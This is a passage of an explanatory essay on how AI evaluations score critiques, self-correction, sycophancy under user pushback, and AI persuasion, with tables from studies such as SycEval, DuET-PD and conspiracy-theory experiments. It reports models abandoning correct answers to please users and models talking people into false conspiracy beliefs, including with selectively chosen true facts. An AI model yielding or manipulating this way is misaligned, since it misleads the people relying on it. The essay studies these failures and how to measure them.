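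Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and revises every answer a critic objects to. Among the answers it revises, it corrects two-thirds of the wrong ones and replaces two-thirds of the right ones with wrong answers.

| | Critic who objects often | Critic who objects rarely |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers criticised | 27 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Right answers criticised | 33 of 70 | 6 of 70 |
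| Answers revised | 60 | 27 |
| Wrong → right | 18 | 14 |
| Right → wrong | 22 | 4 |
| Right at the end | 66 | 80 |

The first critic finds more errors and prompts more than twice as many revisions, but leaves the answers worse overall than before. A test that contained only the 30 initially wrong answers would rank this critic best, even if it measured final accuracy.

### Critics that help people find flaws

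In the OpenAI study *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to criticise summaries of short texts. Some of the reviewers also saw eight criticisms written by a model and could adopt or edit them. Reviewers with this help made about 50% more criticisms. They found fault with 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for reviewers working alone, and their average rating was 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

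Those figures show that the help made reviewers more critical, but not whether the summaries deserved it. Saunders and colleagues recognised that reviewers might be accepting invalid criticisms, so they had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw in each. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The people who had written the summaries also judged 71% of the criticisms made with help to be valid, and 73% of those made without.

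Reviewers with help made more invalid criticisms, even though the percentages are nearly equal. They made 0.96 valid criticisms per summary, compared with 0.62 without help. If those were 71% and 73% of the totals, respectively, the number of invalid criticisms rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. The extra valid criticisms may be worth the extra invalid ones if someone checks each criticism before acting on it. But every summary in this check had a planted flaw, so the result doesn't show how often the help would lead a reviewer to judge a sound summary flawed.

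In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to review computer code. Contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one, so the researchers knew some of the bugs a reviewer should find. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than human reviewers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

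CriticGPT also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. The two results are connected because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include both real bugs and false ones. McAleese and colleagues could make CriticGPT's critiques longer or shorter, but they didn't know which balance between finding real bugs and reporting false ones would help reviewers most. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

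Another test used answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a reviewer read its critique and checked the answer. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second reviewer gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the answers that the first had rated flawless.

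CriticGPT may have picked out answers that were worse, or its critiques may have persuaded some reviewers to give lower ratings. The comparison can't separate these effects, because the reviewers with critiques also saw a selected set of answers. Having other reviewers rate the same selected answers without the critiques could separate them. An independent check of the alleged problems would then show how many were real.

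### How false criticisms enter

Some procedures require a model to criticize an answer even when nothing is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues did this in part of their work, and used separate scores to judge whether the answer needed criticism and whether the criticism was useful. Asking GPT-3.5 to "find problems" with its answer to the snake question likewise called for criticism whether or not the answer needed it.

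The training data can contribute as well. Most of CriticGPT's training examples contained an inserted bug, which gave contractors a definite error to look for when they compared critiques but could also teach a critic to expect a bug in every program. McAleese and colleagues rewarded the critic according to people's overall ratings. They told raters to favour accurate critiques and penalise trivial ones, but a convincing false complaint could still earn a high rating.

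The method of checking affects the balance between missed errors and false alarms. Ma and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B check solutions in two ways. It rejected 56.7% of wrong first answers and 8.8% of right ones when it solved the problem again and compared the answers, but 68.0% of wrong answers and 17.2% of right ones when it checked the solution without solving the problem again. Which method is better depends on how many first answers are wrong and how often another attempt succeeds.

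### Judging a critique by the revised answer

*RealCritic* (2025) scores critiques by whether they lead to correct solutions. The model writes a critique and then a corrected solution, and its score is the share of corrected solutions that are right, however plausible the critiques are.

Accuracy after correction is much closer to a measure of usefulness, but it doesn't show what the critique added. A final accuracy of 60% is an improvement if 40% of the solutions were right at first, but a decline if 70% were. A critic could also score well without finding the mistake, by solving the problem from scratch and putting the answer in its comments. A fair test needs the starting accuracy and a control in which the model tries again without a critique.

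Saunders and colleagues had included such a control. They asked a model to improve its summaries either with one of its own critiques or without any critique. Both methods improved the summaries of large models but did little or nothing for those of small models. For large models, critiques appeared to improve on revision without them only when the model wrote several and used the one it scored as most helpful. When the model wrote eight improved versions without critiques and picked the best, the results were about as good and possibly better.

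*Refining Over Resampling* makes a similar comparison on maths problems. A model produces eight solutions, rewrites each one over four rounds and takes a majority vote. The full method includes a critique in every round, and a reduced version leaves it out. On the same 500-problem set, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B got 29.4% right by voting over its original solutions, 55.6% after rewriting without critiques and 58.0% after rewriting with them. The critiques account for 2.4 points of the 28.6-point gain.

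The critique step also helped on most of the other tests, but several of those tests were very small. On a 40-problem test, it added one right answer for one model and two for another. The main comparison also gave the full method much more computing time than the simple vote, so it doesn't show that rewriting is better than using the same computing time to generate more solutions. The paper tracks the answer change rate and the net benefit separately. Individual rewrites were unreliable, and the vote kept some of their errors out of the final answer.

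The quality of the revised answer can also serve as a training signal. Ma and colleagues compared two rewards for models that critique their own answers. One covered every step, including whether the model judged a solution correctly. The other depended only on whether the final answer was right. Rewarding every step improved the accuracy of the verdicts more, but this didn't reliably lead to more accurate answers. Averaged over seven maths tests, rewarding only the final answer gave better results for Llama-3.1-8B (40.3% against 38.2%) and almost the same results for the two other models.

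### Which claims rest on accuracy

Most claims about self-correction are based on accuracy, although several apply only to particular models or prompts. The best-known claims about critique are based mainly on counts of flaws.

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Models from 2023 often got worse when they reconsidered without feedback | Accuracy, though the wording of the request caused part of the decline |
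| Training can make models better at revising their own answers | Accuracy, with helpful and harmful changes reported separately |
| Revision lowers accuracy for most open models on BoolQ | Accuracy, for 28 models and one procedure |
| A gate can select the useful revisions | Accuracy, but the results are provisional |
| Models revise open-ended answers more readily than multiple-choice ones | The number of changes in correctness |
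| AI critics help people find more flaws | The number of flaws found, partly checked against planted ones |
| Adding a critique improves a model's revised answers | Accuracy, with small gains over revising without one |

OpenAI built critics to help people rate models' answers more accurately, and so to train better models. McAleese and colleagues describe an experiment that would test this by training one model on ratings from reviewers who had the critic's help and another on ratings from reviewers who didn't, then comparing the code the two models write. They considered the experiment too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They acknowledge that this assumption could fail if the critic introduced consistent errors of its own into the ratings.

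## Models answering a user who disagrees

A user who disputes a model's answer may be right or wrong. In a pushback test, researchers ask a model a question with a known answer, dispute its reply and record whether its next answer differs. The objection may be just "Are you sure?", or it may name another answer, give an argument or cite an invented source. Researchers usually interpret changed answers as sycophancy.

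Many of these tests can record only changes for the worse. In SycophancyEval, a widely used test described in *No Matter Who You Are*, the user disputes answers that the model got right. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), which covers 1.2 million trials on medical questions, drops every multi-turn conversation in which the model's first answer was wrong. In the remaining conversations, the user then makes a false medical claim. Both designs are sound for measuring the harm rate, but they can't show whether the same model would accept a correction.

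### What SycEval's 58% contains

SycEval records both changes to a right answer and changes to a wrong one. Fanous and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about maths and medicine, then disputed the answers with objections of four strengths. The weakest was a plain contradiction, and the others added a claim of expertise, a justification and finally an invented citation. When the model's first answer was wrong, any objection that argued for a specific answer supported the right one.

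The headline figure of 58.19% combines the 43.52% of cases that went from wrong to right with the 14.66% that went from right to wrong. The proportions of the two differed greatly between the two subjects.

| Subject | Wrong → right | Right → wrong | Corrections as a share of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4,853 | 531 | 90% |
| Medicine | 1,826 | 1,719 | 52% |
| Both | 6,679 | 2,250 | 75% |

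In maths, nine out of ten "sycophantic" changes were corrections. In medicine, the models lost almost as many right answers as they gained.

The 14.66% figure understates how easily the models gave up right answers, because it is a share of all cases, including those where the first answer was wrong. At least 43.52% of cases started with a wrong answer, so at most 56.48% started with a right one. The harm rate, meaning the share of right first answers that the models gave up, was therefore at least about 26%.

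The simulated user often supplied the right answer when the model was wrong, so a model could gain a lot by deferring. The net gain of almost 29 points therefore doesn't show that pushback makes models more accurate in general. Fanous and colleagues also found that plain contradictions produced the highest rate of corrections, while invented citations produced the highest rate of harmful changes.

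Later papers don't always report how many of the changes were improvements. *PARROT* (2025), which introduces another sycophancy test, notes that most were from wrong to right. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, cite only the 58.19% figure, just after defining sycophancy as moving towards the user's position regardless of the facts, so a reader could easily take it as the share of cases in which models gave up a correct answer.

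A pooled rate also depends heavily on which questions the researchers include. Gupta and colleagues tested small open models with a user who suggested the right answer when the model had been wrong and a wrong answer when it had been right. Qwen3-4B adopted the user's answer in 42.4% of replies when that answer was right and 1.0% when it was wrong. If those rates held, the model would adopt the user's answer about 5% of the time on a test where it first got 90% of the questions right, and about 38% of the time on one where it first got 90% wrong. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the rates for right and wrong suggestions separately.

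Gupta and colleagues also questioned SycEval's finding that models gave way more often when the objection came with the question than when it followed the answer (61.75% against 56.52% in maths). At the two weakest levels of objection, only the objections that came with the question named an answer. When Gupta and colleagues made both kinds name one, the order reversed in three of their five comparisons. They didn't test SycEval's commercial models, so how much this difference affected the original result is unknown.

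### The objection from FIGS

In September 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues introduced the FIGS benchmark and tested their objection that SycEval gives corrections and capitulations the same label. They repeated SycEval's procedure on 400 questions with a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and examined its replies to the strongest form of pushback.

The result depended first on which model graded the answers. GPT-4o, the grader in the original study, marked 93 of the 400 cases as sycophantic. Given the same replies, the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash marked only 40, so most of GPT-4o's 93 seem to be grading errors.

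Pulipaka and colleagues then had their own judge, another language model, read each whole exchange. It found no sycophancy in 20 of the 40 remaining cases, and the researchers checked those 20 by hand. In nine, the model had properly corrected a wrong answer. In the other 11, it had kept a right answer but the grader had marked the new wording wrong, for instance when the reply opened with a small concession.

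They are wrong to describe all 20 cases that both methods flagged as ones where the model gave up a right answer. Gemini recorded only 19 changes from right to wrong, and the 11 grading errors account for most of those. The replication is good evidence that a count of changes can include corrections and grading errors, but it doesn't give a reliable figure for how often GPT-5.6-Luna gave in.

The same team applied the scoring from SYCON Bench, which counts changes of stance, to 55 conversations in which the user gives valid new evidence. It recorded a change of side in 25. The FIGS judge found nothing wrong with 14 of those and failed the other 11 for reasons unrelated to the change. In SYCON Bench's own debates, the user repeats the same disagreement without evidence, so the result is a warning about using its scores for a different purpose.

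### When giving way is a fault

There is a reasonable case for counting every change. A user who writes only "I think you're wrong" has given no argument. If a model then drops its answer, people who sound doubtful will get different answers from people who don't, and neither group can rely on what they are told. Even when the new answer is right, the change may be unwarranted, and the model may next give way to a user who is mistaken. On this view, changing a wrong answer to a right one without evidence is still a sign of unreliability.

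This argument is strongest for models that follow right and wrong users at similar rates. In the tests by Gupta and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B adopted 77.8% of the right answers that users named and 43.5% of the wrong ones, so its corrections are weak evidence of how it would treat a mistaken user. With Qwen3-4B, the rates of 42.4% and 1.0% suggest that the objection mostly changed wrong answers. The two rates come from different questions, so the model may simply have been less sure of its wrong answers. But a model that changes its answer mainly when it is unsure, and is usually unsure when it is wrong, behaves much as a user would want.

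An objection without a reason can also be evidence, because people are more likely to dispute a wrong answer than a right one. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. Users dispute 5% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, which makes 40 objections to right answers and 80 to wrong ones. Two-thirds of the disputed answers are wrong, so the model has good reason to check its work when someone objects. Most pushback tests remove this information by disputing every answer, or only the right ones.

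A model that never changes its answer would keep all 40 of the disputed right answers and all 80 of the wrong ones. It would get a perfect score on a test that disputed only right answers. In its version of the SycEval test, *Don't Blame The Preferences* calls changes from wrong to right "not clearly an error" and leaves them out of the score. This sensibly avoids penalising corrections, but it doesn't reward them either, so detecting a stubborn model requires a second measure.

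### Training against pressure

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of right answers that four small open models gave up under pressure (the yielding rate) and the share of wrong answers they corrected after seeing evidence (the updating rate). If a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" If the first answer was wrong, the model received a passage supporting the right one, presented either as a reference note or as the user's opinion.

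Before any extra training, Llama-3.1-8B yielded to a user's doubts 70.5% of the time on average and updated 60.7% of the time when the evidence came as a note. Qwen3-8B yielded only 17.1% of the time and updated 53.7% of the time. All four models were less likely to accept the evidence when the user presented it as their own opinion. A model can therefore yield often to a user's doubts and still give the user's evidence too little weight.

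Ma, Zou and colleagues then trained each model on pairs of replies, one marked as better than the other. They used one set of pairs to teach the model to keep right answers under pressure, and another to teach it to accept evidence. Joint training used both sets. The table gives the changes for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points. A successful method would lower yielding and raise updating.

| Questions | Training | Yielding | Updating from a note | Updating from the user |
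|---|---|---|---|---|
| EX-FEVER (checking claims) | Against pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| | Joint | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| AQuA (maths) | Against pressure | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| | Joint | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | Against pressure | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| | Joint | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | Against pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
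| | Joint | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |

On EX-FEVER, training against pressure cut yielding by 32.9 percentage points and updating by about 50. A test of resistance alone would have shown a large improvement. On a separate set of EX-FEVER questions, the untrained model yielded 91.2% of the time and updated from a note 79.9% of the time. If the two sets of questions were similar, the trained model still gave up more than half of its right answers under pressure and accepted good evidence only about a quarter of the time.

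That result was among the worst. On PopQA, the same kind of training reduced yielding even more and improved updating. The paper's count of trade-offs makes the problem look more uniform than it was, because it includes cases where one updating rate fell by only one to three points.

Joint training did better. On EX-FEVER, it kept most of the reduction in yielding and removed the loss in updating. It improved both behaviours in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B each improved on three sets, Llama-3.2-3B on two and Qwen3-8B on one. Gemma-3-4B missed the fourth set only because one updating rate fell by half a point, while Qwen3-8B became more likely to yield on three of the four sets. Before training, Qwen3-8B gave up right answers least often, so it had the least room to improve.

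Because the evidence passages always supported the right answer, the study doesn't show whether joint training teaches a model to judge evidence or only to accept anything that looks like a reference note. Adding passages that support wrong answers would help distinguish the two.

Instructing a model to resist pressure may do less damage than training it to do so. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight recent models in longer conversations, with and without an instruction to put accuracy first. The instruction reduced sycophancy in all eight, for example from 27.4% to 3.1% of scenarios for GPT-6 Astra. No model broke the rule about updating on new evidence in either condition. Stronger models may therefore be able to resist pressure without becoming closed to evidence, but small losses in openness can go undetected when no model breaks the rule. Shapira and colleagues used a more sensitive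 test and found that instructions against sycophancy reduced deference to reliable sources.

In FIGS, the instruction also made models more likely to ignore or dismiss what users said about their feelings, an effect no accuracy measure would detect. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, these failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8% of the scenarios designed to test for them.

### Letting the model finish its reply

A pushback test can also make a model look worse by cutting its reply short. In a November 2026 study, Lee gave small open models multiple-choice questions and told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Each model then wrote a reply of at most 96 or 1,024 tokens (word fragments) before choosing its final answer.

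| Model and questions | Reply limit | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Net accuracy change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points (−3.3 to +0.6) |
| | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points (+2.9 to +8.5) |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points (−5.1 to −0.3) |
| | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points (+0.9 to +6.8) |
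| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 tokens | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 points (−1.7 to +1.3) |
| | 1,024 tokens | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points (+2.1 to +5.9) |

On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 1.3 points with short replies, a change small enough to be chance. With long replies, it rose by 5.7 points, mainly because the model corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers instead of 12.3%.

The harm rate rose as well, from 8.4% to 13.6%. Someone who counted only abandoned right answers would therefore conclude that longer replies made Qwen3-4B more sycophantic. But in 1,000 questions, the model abandoned about 90 right answers and corrected about 147 wrong ones, so it ended with about 57 more right answers than if it had never reconsidered.

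The wording of a model's reply is a poor guide to whether its answer changed. The model OLMo-2-7B opened about 80% of its long replies on MMLU with a concession such as "You're right", but it gave up only 19.7% of its right answers. Its accuracy rose by 2.2 points with long replies, though this could be due to chance.

Lee tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, run in compressed form, on multiple-choice questions with a single wording of the objection. Larger models, open-ended questions or users who give reasons could produce different results.

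The missing control is a more serious problem. The models gave their first answers as a single letter, with no reasoning, so the reply to the objection was their first chance to reason about the question. Some or all of the 5.7 points may come from that reasoning rather than from the user's doubt. A fair comparison would let the model reason for up to 1,024 tokens and answer again without any objection. Lee's comparison of short and long replies still supports the narrower conclusion that a strict length limit can hide a model's ability to correct itself.

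Reply length may also affect whether yielding and correcting are linked inside the model. Ma, Zou and colleagues suggest that training against one damages the other because both depend on the same internal parts. On TruthfulQA, the two behaviours shared 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons most involved in each. The researchers also found that pressure and evidence shift a model's internal activity in similar directions, with a typical similarity of about 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

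The second finding is weak support. Both shifts compare a conversation that has a follow-up message with one that doesn't, so any effect common to all follow-up messages would appear in both. Lee tried a related measurement and withdrew it after randomly shuffled labels gave similarities of 0.6 to 0.9.

As a different test, Lee trained a classifier to separate the wrong answers a model would correct from those it would keep. With short replies, the classifier also helped predict which right answers the model would abandon. With long replies, it added no predictive value beyond the model's initial confidence. If that holds for other models, the trade-off may result partly from making models answer before they have finished reasoning.

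Directly adjusting Qwen3-4B's internal activity had the same drawback when the model had to answer without reasoning. The adjustment stopped it from giving up right answers, which it had done 6.1% of the time, but also lowered its recovery rate from 13.8% to 1.5%. Overall accuracy didn't change.

### Persuaders who argue for right and wrong answers

Some researchers replace the brief objection with a persuader who argues over several turns. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) built such a test, DuET-PD, from 2,246 multiple-choice questions about academic subjects and safety. The persuader argues for the right answer if the model's first answer was wrong, and for a plausible wrong answer if the first was right. The persuader makes three attempts, and the model answers the question again after each.

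The table gives results for the academic questions after the third attempt, averaged over several styles of argument. The gap is the recovery rate minus the harm rate. The last row shows a hypothetical model that ignores all disagreement.

| Model | Right at first | Recovery rate (persuader right) | Harm rate (persuader wrong) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.9% | 85.3% | 51.1% | 34.2 points |
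| GPT-4o-mini | 43.1% | 96.4% | 71.3% | 25.1 points |
| Qwen2-7B | 40.0% | 85.0% | 67.8% | 17.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.4% | 98.7% | 96.7% | 2.1 points |
| Never changes its answer | Any | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

Llama-3.1-8B accepted almost every argument. It would rank first of the five on a test with only corrective arguments and last on one with only misleading arguments. A model that never changes its answer would come first on the misleading arguments, although it is no better than Llama at distinguishing right from wrong. The choice of score also affects the order of the real models. Qwen2-7B resisted misleading arguments slightly better than GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-4o-mini's responses differed more between right and wrong persuaders.

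The gap shows that a model moves in the right direction more often than the wrong one, but not that it can recognise a good argument. The corrective and misleading arguments concern different questions, and a model may give up wrong answers more readily because it was less sure of them, however good or bad the argument is.

Net accuracy would be a poor summary of this test. If each model answered every question and then responded to the persuader assigned to it, GPT-4o's accuracy would rise from 55.9% to 65.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 37.4% to 63.1%. Llama gains more because the persuader argues for the right answer exactly when the model is wrong, so a model that is often wrong can raise its accuracy by giving in.

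In the paper's best-known result, Tan and colleagues report that GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 27.3% under sustained misleading persuasion. That figure covers all the academic questions, including the 44.1% that GPT-4o got wrong before anyone argued with it. The model gave up about half of its initially correct answers.

Tan and colleagues also report that newer open models were more sycophantic than older ones, and the Qwen results support this. Qwen2.5-7B's rate of accepting corrections was about 13 points higher than Qwen2-7B's, but its harm rate was 22 points higher, so it was more compliant and less discriminating.

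### Why a resistance score rewards ignoring everyone

Other tests use only misleading persuaders. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) has one model try to talk another into a false answer, and defines the listener's resistance as:

Resistance = 1 − persuasion success rate.

A program that repeated its first answer no matter what the user wrote would get a perfect score of 1. The score is still useful for finding models that are easy to mislead, because a low score is bad under any interpretation. A high score can mean either that a model has good judgment or that it doesn't respond to arguments at all.

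Huang, Kwak and An use a similar score in their belief-resistance study from January 2026. Six models answered yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and hateful language, then received up to four rounds of misinformation. The researchers define robustness as 100 minus the percentage of all questions on which the model went from right to wrong. A model can therefore score 100 by never changing its answer or by getting every first answer wrong.

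Robustness varied widely between models and subjects. The smallest model gave in almost immediately, but one 7-billion-parameter model resisted better than the 72-billion-parameter model from the same family. Overall, models were least robust on medical questions. These results are good evidence that a determined persuader can talk many models out of right answers, but they don't show which model an evaluator should prefer for conversations in which the user is sometimes right.

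The difference matters when researchers use such a score to guide training. Tan and colleagues compared two kinds of training for Llama-3.1-8B. One rewarded the model only for refuting misleading arguments. The other, which they call Holistic DPO, also rewarded it for accepting corrections. They report that only Holistic DPO improved both resistance to misleading arguments and openness to correction. On the safety questions, it raised accuracy under misleading persuasion from 4.2% to 76.5%. A model that resisted all persuasion could match that figure, so the evidence for balance comes from the half of the test that offers corrections.

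*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) had already tried a balanced approach on trivia questions, generating branching conversations between models and rewarding the listener for accepting persuasion only when that improved its answer. The trained models resisted misinformation while accepting corrections. With the joint-training results from Ma, Zou and colleagues, that makes three studies in which rewarding both behaviours worked at least some of the time, though their Qwen3-8B results show that it can also make a resistant model give in more easily.

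Huang, Kwak and An trained models only to resist persuasion, using 400 cases for each model in which it had started with the right answer and a persuader had talked it into the wrong one. The training raised GPT-4o-mini's robustness from 60.1% to 98.6%, while the two Llama models stayed below 14%. To check for side effects, the researchers confirmed that GPT-4o-mini still got 94.2% of its first answers right. This check can't detect stubbornness because it only covers answers given before anyone disagrees with the model. Giving the trained model good arguments against its wrong first answers would show whether it had learned to recognise misinformation or to ignore disagreement.

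## Persuading people on questions with a known answer

People also meet advisers who are right and advisers who are wrong, and an experiment can include both if its questions have known answers. Three sets of experiments did this with AI persuaders. In all of them the AI changed many minds, but whether people's beliefs became more accurate depended mainly on whether the AI argued for the correct answer.

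### A quiz with paid persuaders

In Liu and colleagues' main experiment, 888 people answered ten questions with two options each. One group took the quiz alone. The others chatted with a person or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet before answering each question, and this persuader argued for a randomly assigned option. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive human persuaders earned bonuses.

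The overall compliance rates were 67.5% for Claude and 59.9% for human persuaders. The table splits these rates by the side the persuader argued for, and compares accuracy with the solo score of 70.2%.

| Persuader and side | Compliance | Accuracy | Difference from taking the quiz alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, right answer | 88.6% | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| Human, right answer | 85.1% | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
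| Claude, wrong answer | 45.7% | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| Human, wrong answer | 35.4% | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

People complied with Claude more than with the human persuaders, so Claude helped them more when it argued for the right answer and misled them more when it argued for the wrong one.

Compliance isn't the same as belief change, because some answers would have matched the persuader's assigned answer anyway. If the persuaders had written nothing, about 70% of answers would have matched when the assigned answer was right, and about 30% when it was wrong. Claude's 45.7% compliance for wrong answers is below half, but well above that 30%.

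### Why compliance and accuracy differ in the table

Compliance and accuracy should be equal in the first two rows, where everyone who complies is right. For Claude they differ by 6.2 points.

Most of the difference comes from forecasting questions, which made up about a third of the quiz. One asked whether the S&P 500 share index would close higher on a date two weeks later. Nobody knew the answers yet, so Liu and colleagues gave persuaders the trend over the previous two weeks. They treated the trend as the right answer when calculating compliance, but used the actual outcome for accuracy. The trend matched the outcome on 14 of the 18 forecasting questions. On the other four, a quiz taker who followed a supposedly truthful persuader counted as compliant but wrong.

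If people followed Claude equally often on all the forecasts, this mismatch would account for about 4 of the 6.2 points. Leaving the forecasts out gives a cleaner comparison. Without them, Claude raised accuracy by about 14 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by about 19 when it argued for wrong ones, compared with about 8 and 9 points for human persuaders. Including the forecasts had made Claude's effects look smaller in both directions.

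### How often the persuader has to be right

The table applies the results for the full quiz to persuaders who are right at different rates.

| Share of questions on which the persuader is right | Net effect of Claude | Net effect of a human persuader |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −6.9 points | −3.1 points |
| 50% | −1.5 points | 0 |
| 70% | +4.0 points | +3.1 points |
| 90% | +9.5 points | +6.2 points |

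Human persuaders do as much good as harm when they are right 50% of the time, while Claude does so at about 55%. If both were right equally often, Claude would help more than a human only if they were right more than about 62% of the time.

In the experiment, persuaders argued for the right answer about half the time, so quiz takers' higher compliance with Claude did not make their answers more accurate overall. But their average confidence in those answers was higher when they talked to Claude (78.9%) than when they worked alone (66.5%).

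The 55% threshold is uncertain and depends on the questions used. The difference between Claude's gain of 12.2 points and its loss of 15.1 is small enough to be chance. On 12 of the questions, people working alone were right more than 90% of the time, which left almost no room for a truthful persuader to help. Without those questions, Claude's gain was 15.3 points and its loss 10.9, and the threshold fell to about 42%.

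In a follow-up with the model DeepSeek v3, Liu and colleagues replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. DeepSeek raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 17.5 points when it argued for wrong ones, so it would have to be right about 68% of the time to avoid lowering accuracy overall. On the question types used in both experiments, overall compliance with DeepSeek was not significantly higher than with the human persuaders. That comparison does not show how much more DeepSeek lowered accuracy when it argued for wrong answers than it raised accuracy when it argued for right ones.

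### Talking people into and out of conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked each participant to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true, and the researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75. An AI then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their confidence again.

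The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief started at about 55 on average. It rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it. The difference in size between these shifts could easily be chance. Judged only by how far beliefs moved, the AI was about equally good at both tasks.

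To judge accuracy, an evaluator also has to know whether the theories were true. Costello and colleagues had an AI model with web access check them, and it rated 91% false and 2% true. If someone's belief in a false theory starts at 55%, a fall of the average size improves their Brier score from 0.30 to 0.18, while a rise of the average size worsens it to 0.47. The two movements are nearly equal, but the rise changes the score more because the Brier score penalises large errors more heavily.

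When a claim is known to be false, a fall in belief in it is a gain in accuracy. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories, including the theory that the Moon landings were faked. The Moon landings were real, so people who came to doubt that theory became more accurate.

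But some conspiracy theories are true. Liu and colleagues' follow-up quiz included the true statements that tobacco companies hid evidence that smoking is deadly and that the CIA tested LSD on unwitting citizens. Talking someone out of either belief would look like successful debunking but make that person less accurate. If a group lowers its confidence in a set of theories from 55% to 43%, its average Brier score improves only if fewer than 49% of the theories are true. The theories in the 2026 experiments easily met that condition.

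Large changes were more common among people who heard arguments against their theory, another difference that the averages don't show. Belief moved by at least 40 points in the AI's direction for 16% of them, but for only 7% of people who heard arguments in favour. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage when people make large changes.

Large changes in belief matter if the aim is to get people to abandon a theory completely, but they aren't better by the Brier score. If one person's confidence in a false theory falls from 55% to 15%, their score improves by 0.28. If four people each fall from 55% to 45%, the total movement is the same, but their scores improve by a combined 0.40.

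### Accurate arguments and later corrections

Costello and colleagues also had AI models check the factual claims made in the conversations. They repeated the experiment with standard GPT-4o, and then again with an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief change, arguing for | False claims, arguing for | Belief change, arguing against | False claims, arguing against |
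|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without usual safeguards | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Standard, accurate arguments only | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 | 4.0% |

The instruction cut the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds but left debunking about as effective as before. Part of the reduction came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the AI was supposed to promote a theory but failed to argue for it, and often argued against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the AI did argue for the theory, its effect was still smaller, at 64% of the standard version's.

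However, the AI didn't need false claims to mislead people. Costello and colleagues found that among conversations in which standard GPT-4o promoted a theory, belief still rose by 11.5 points in the quarter with the most accurate claims. An AI can choose true but suggestive facts and leave out the context that would explain them. Checking a persuader's statements therefore doesn't show whether the listener ends up believing something true.

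A further experiment with four newer models shows that persuasion scores and accuracy scores can rank models in opposite orders. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14.0 points. GPT-5.2 was therefore by far the worst of the four at moving people towards the assigned side, but it was the only one that made their beliefs more accurate.

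After hearing an AI's arguments for a theory, participants learned that the AI had probably misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this correction lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before they heard the arguments, at least for the moment.

The correction looks less effective, though, when compared with hearing only arguments against the theory. People who heard only those arguments ended 12.1 points below where they started, so people whom the AI misled and then corrected still had about 6 points more belief than they might have had. Costello and colleagues measured belief straight after the correction, so their result doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

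### An assistant with a track record

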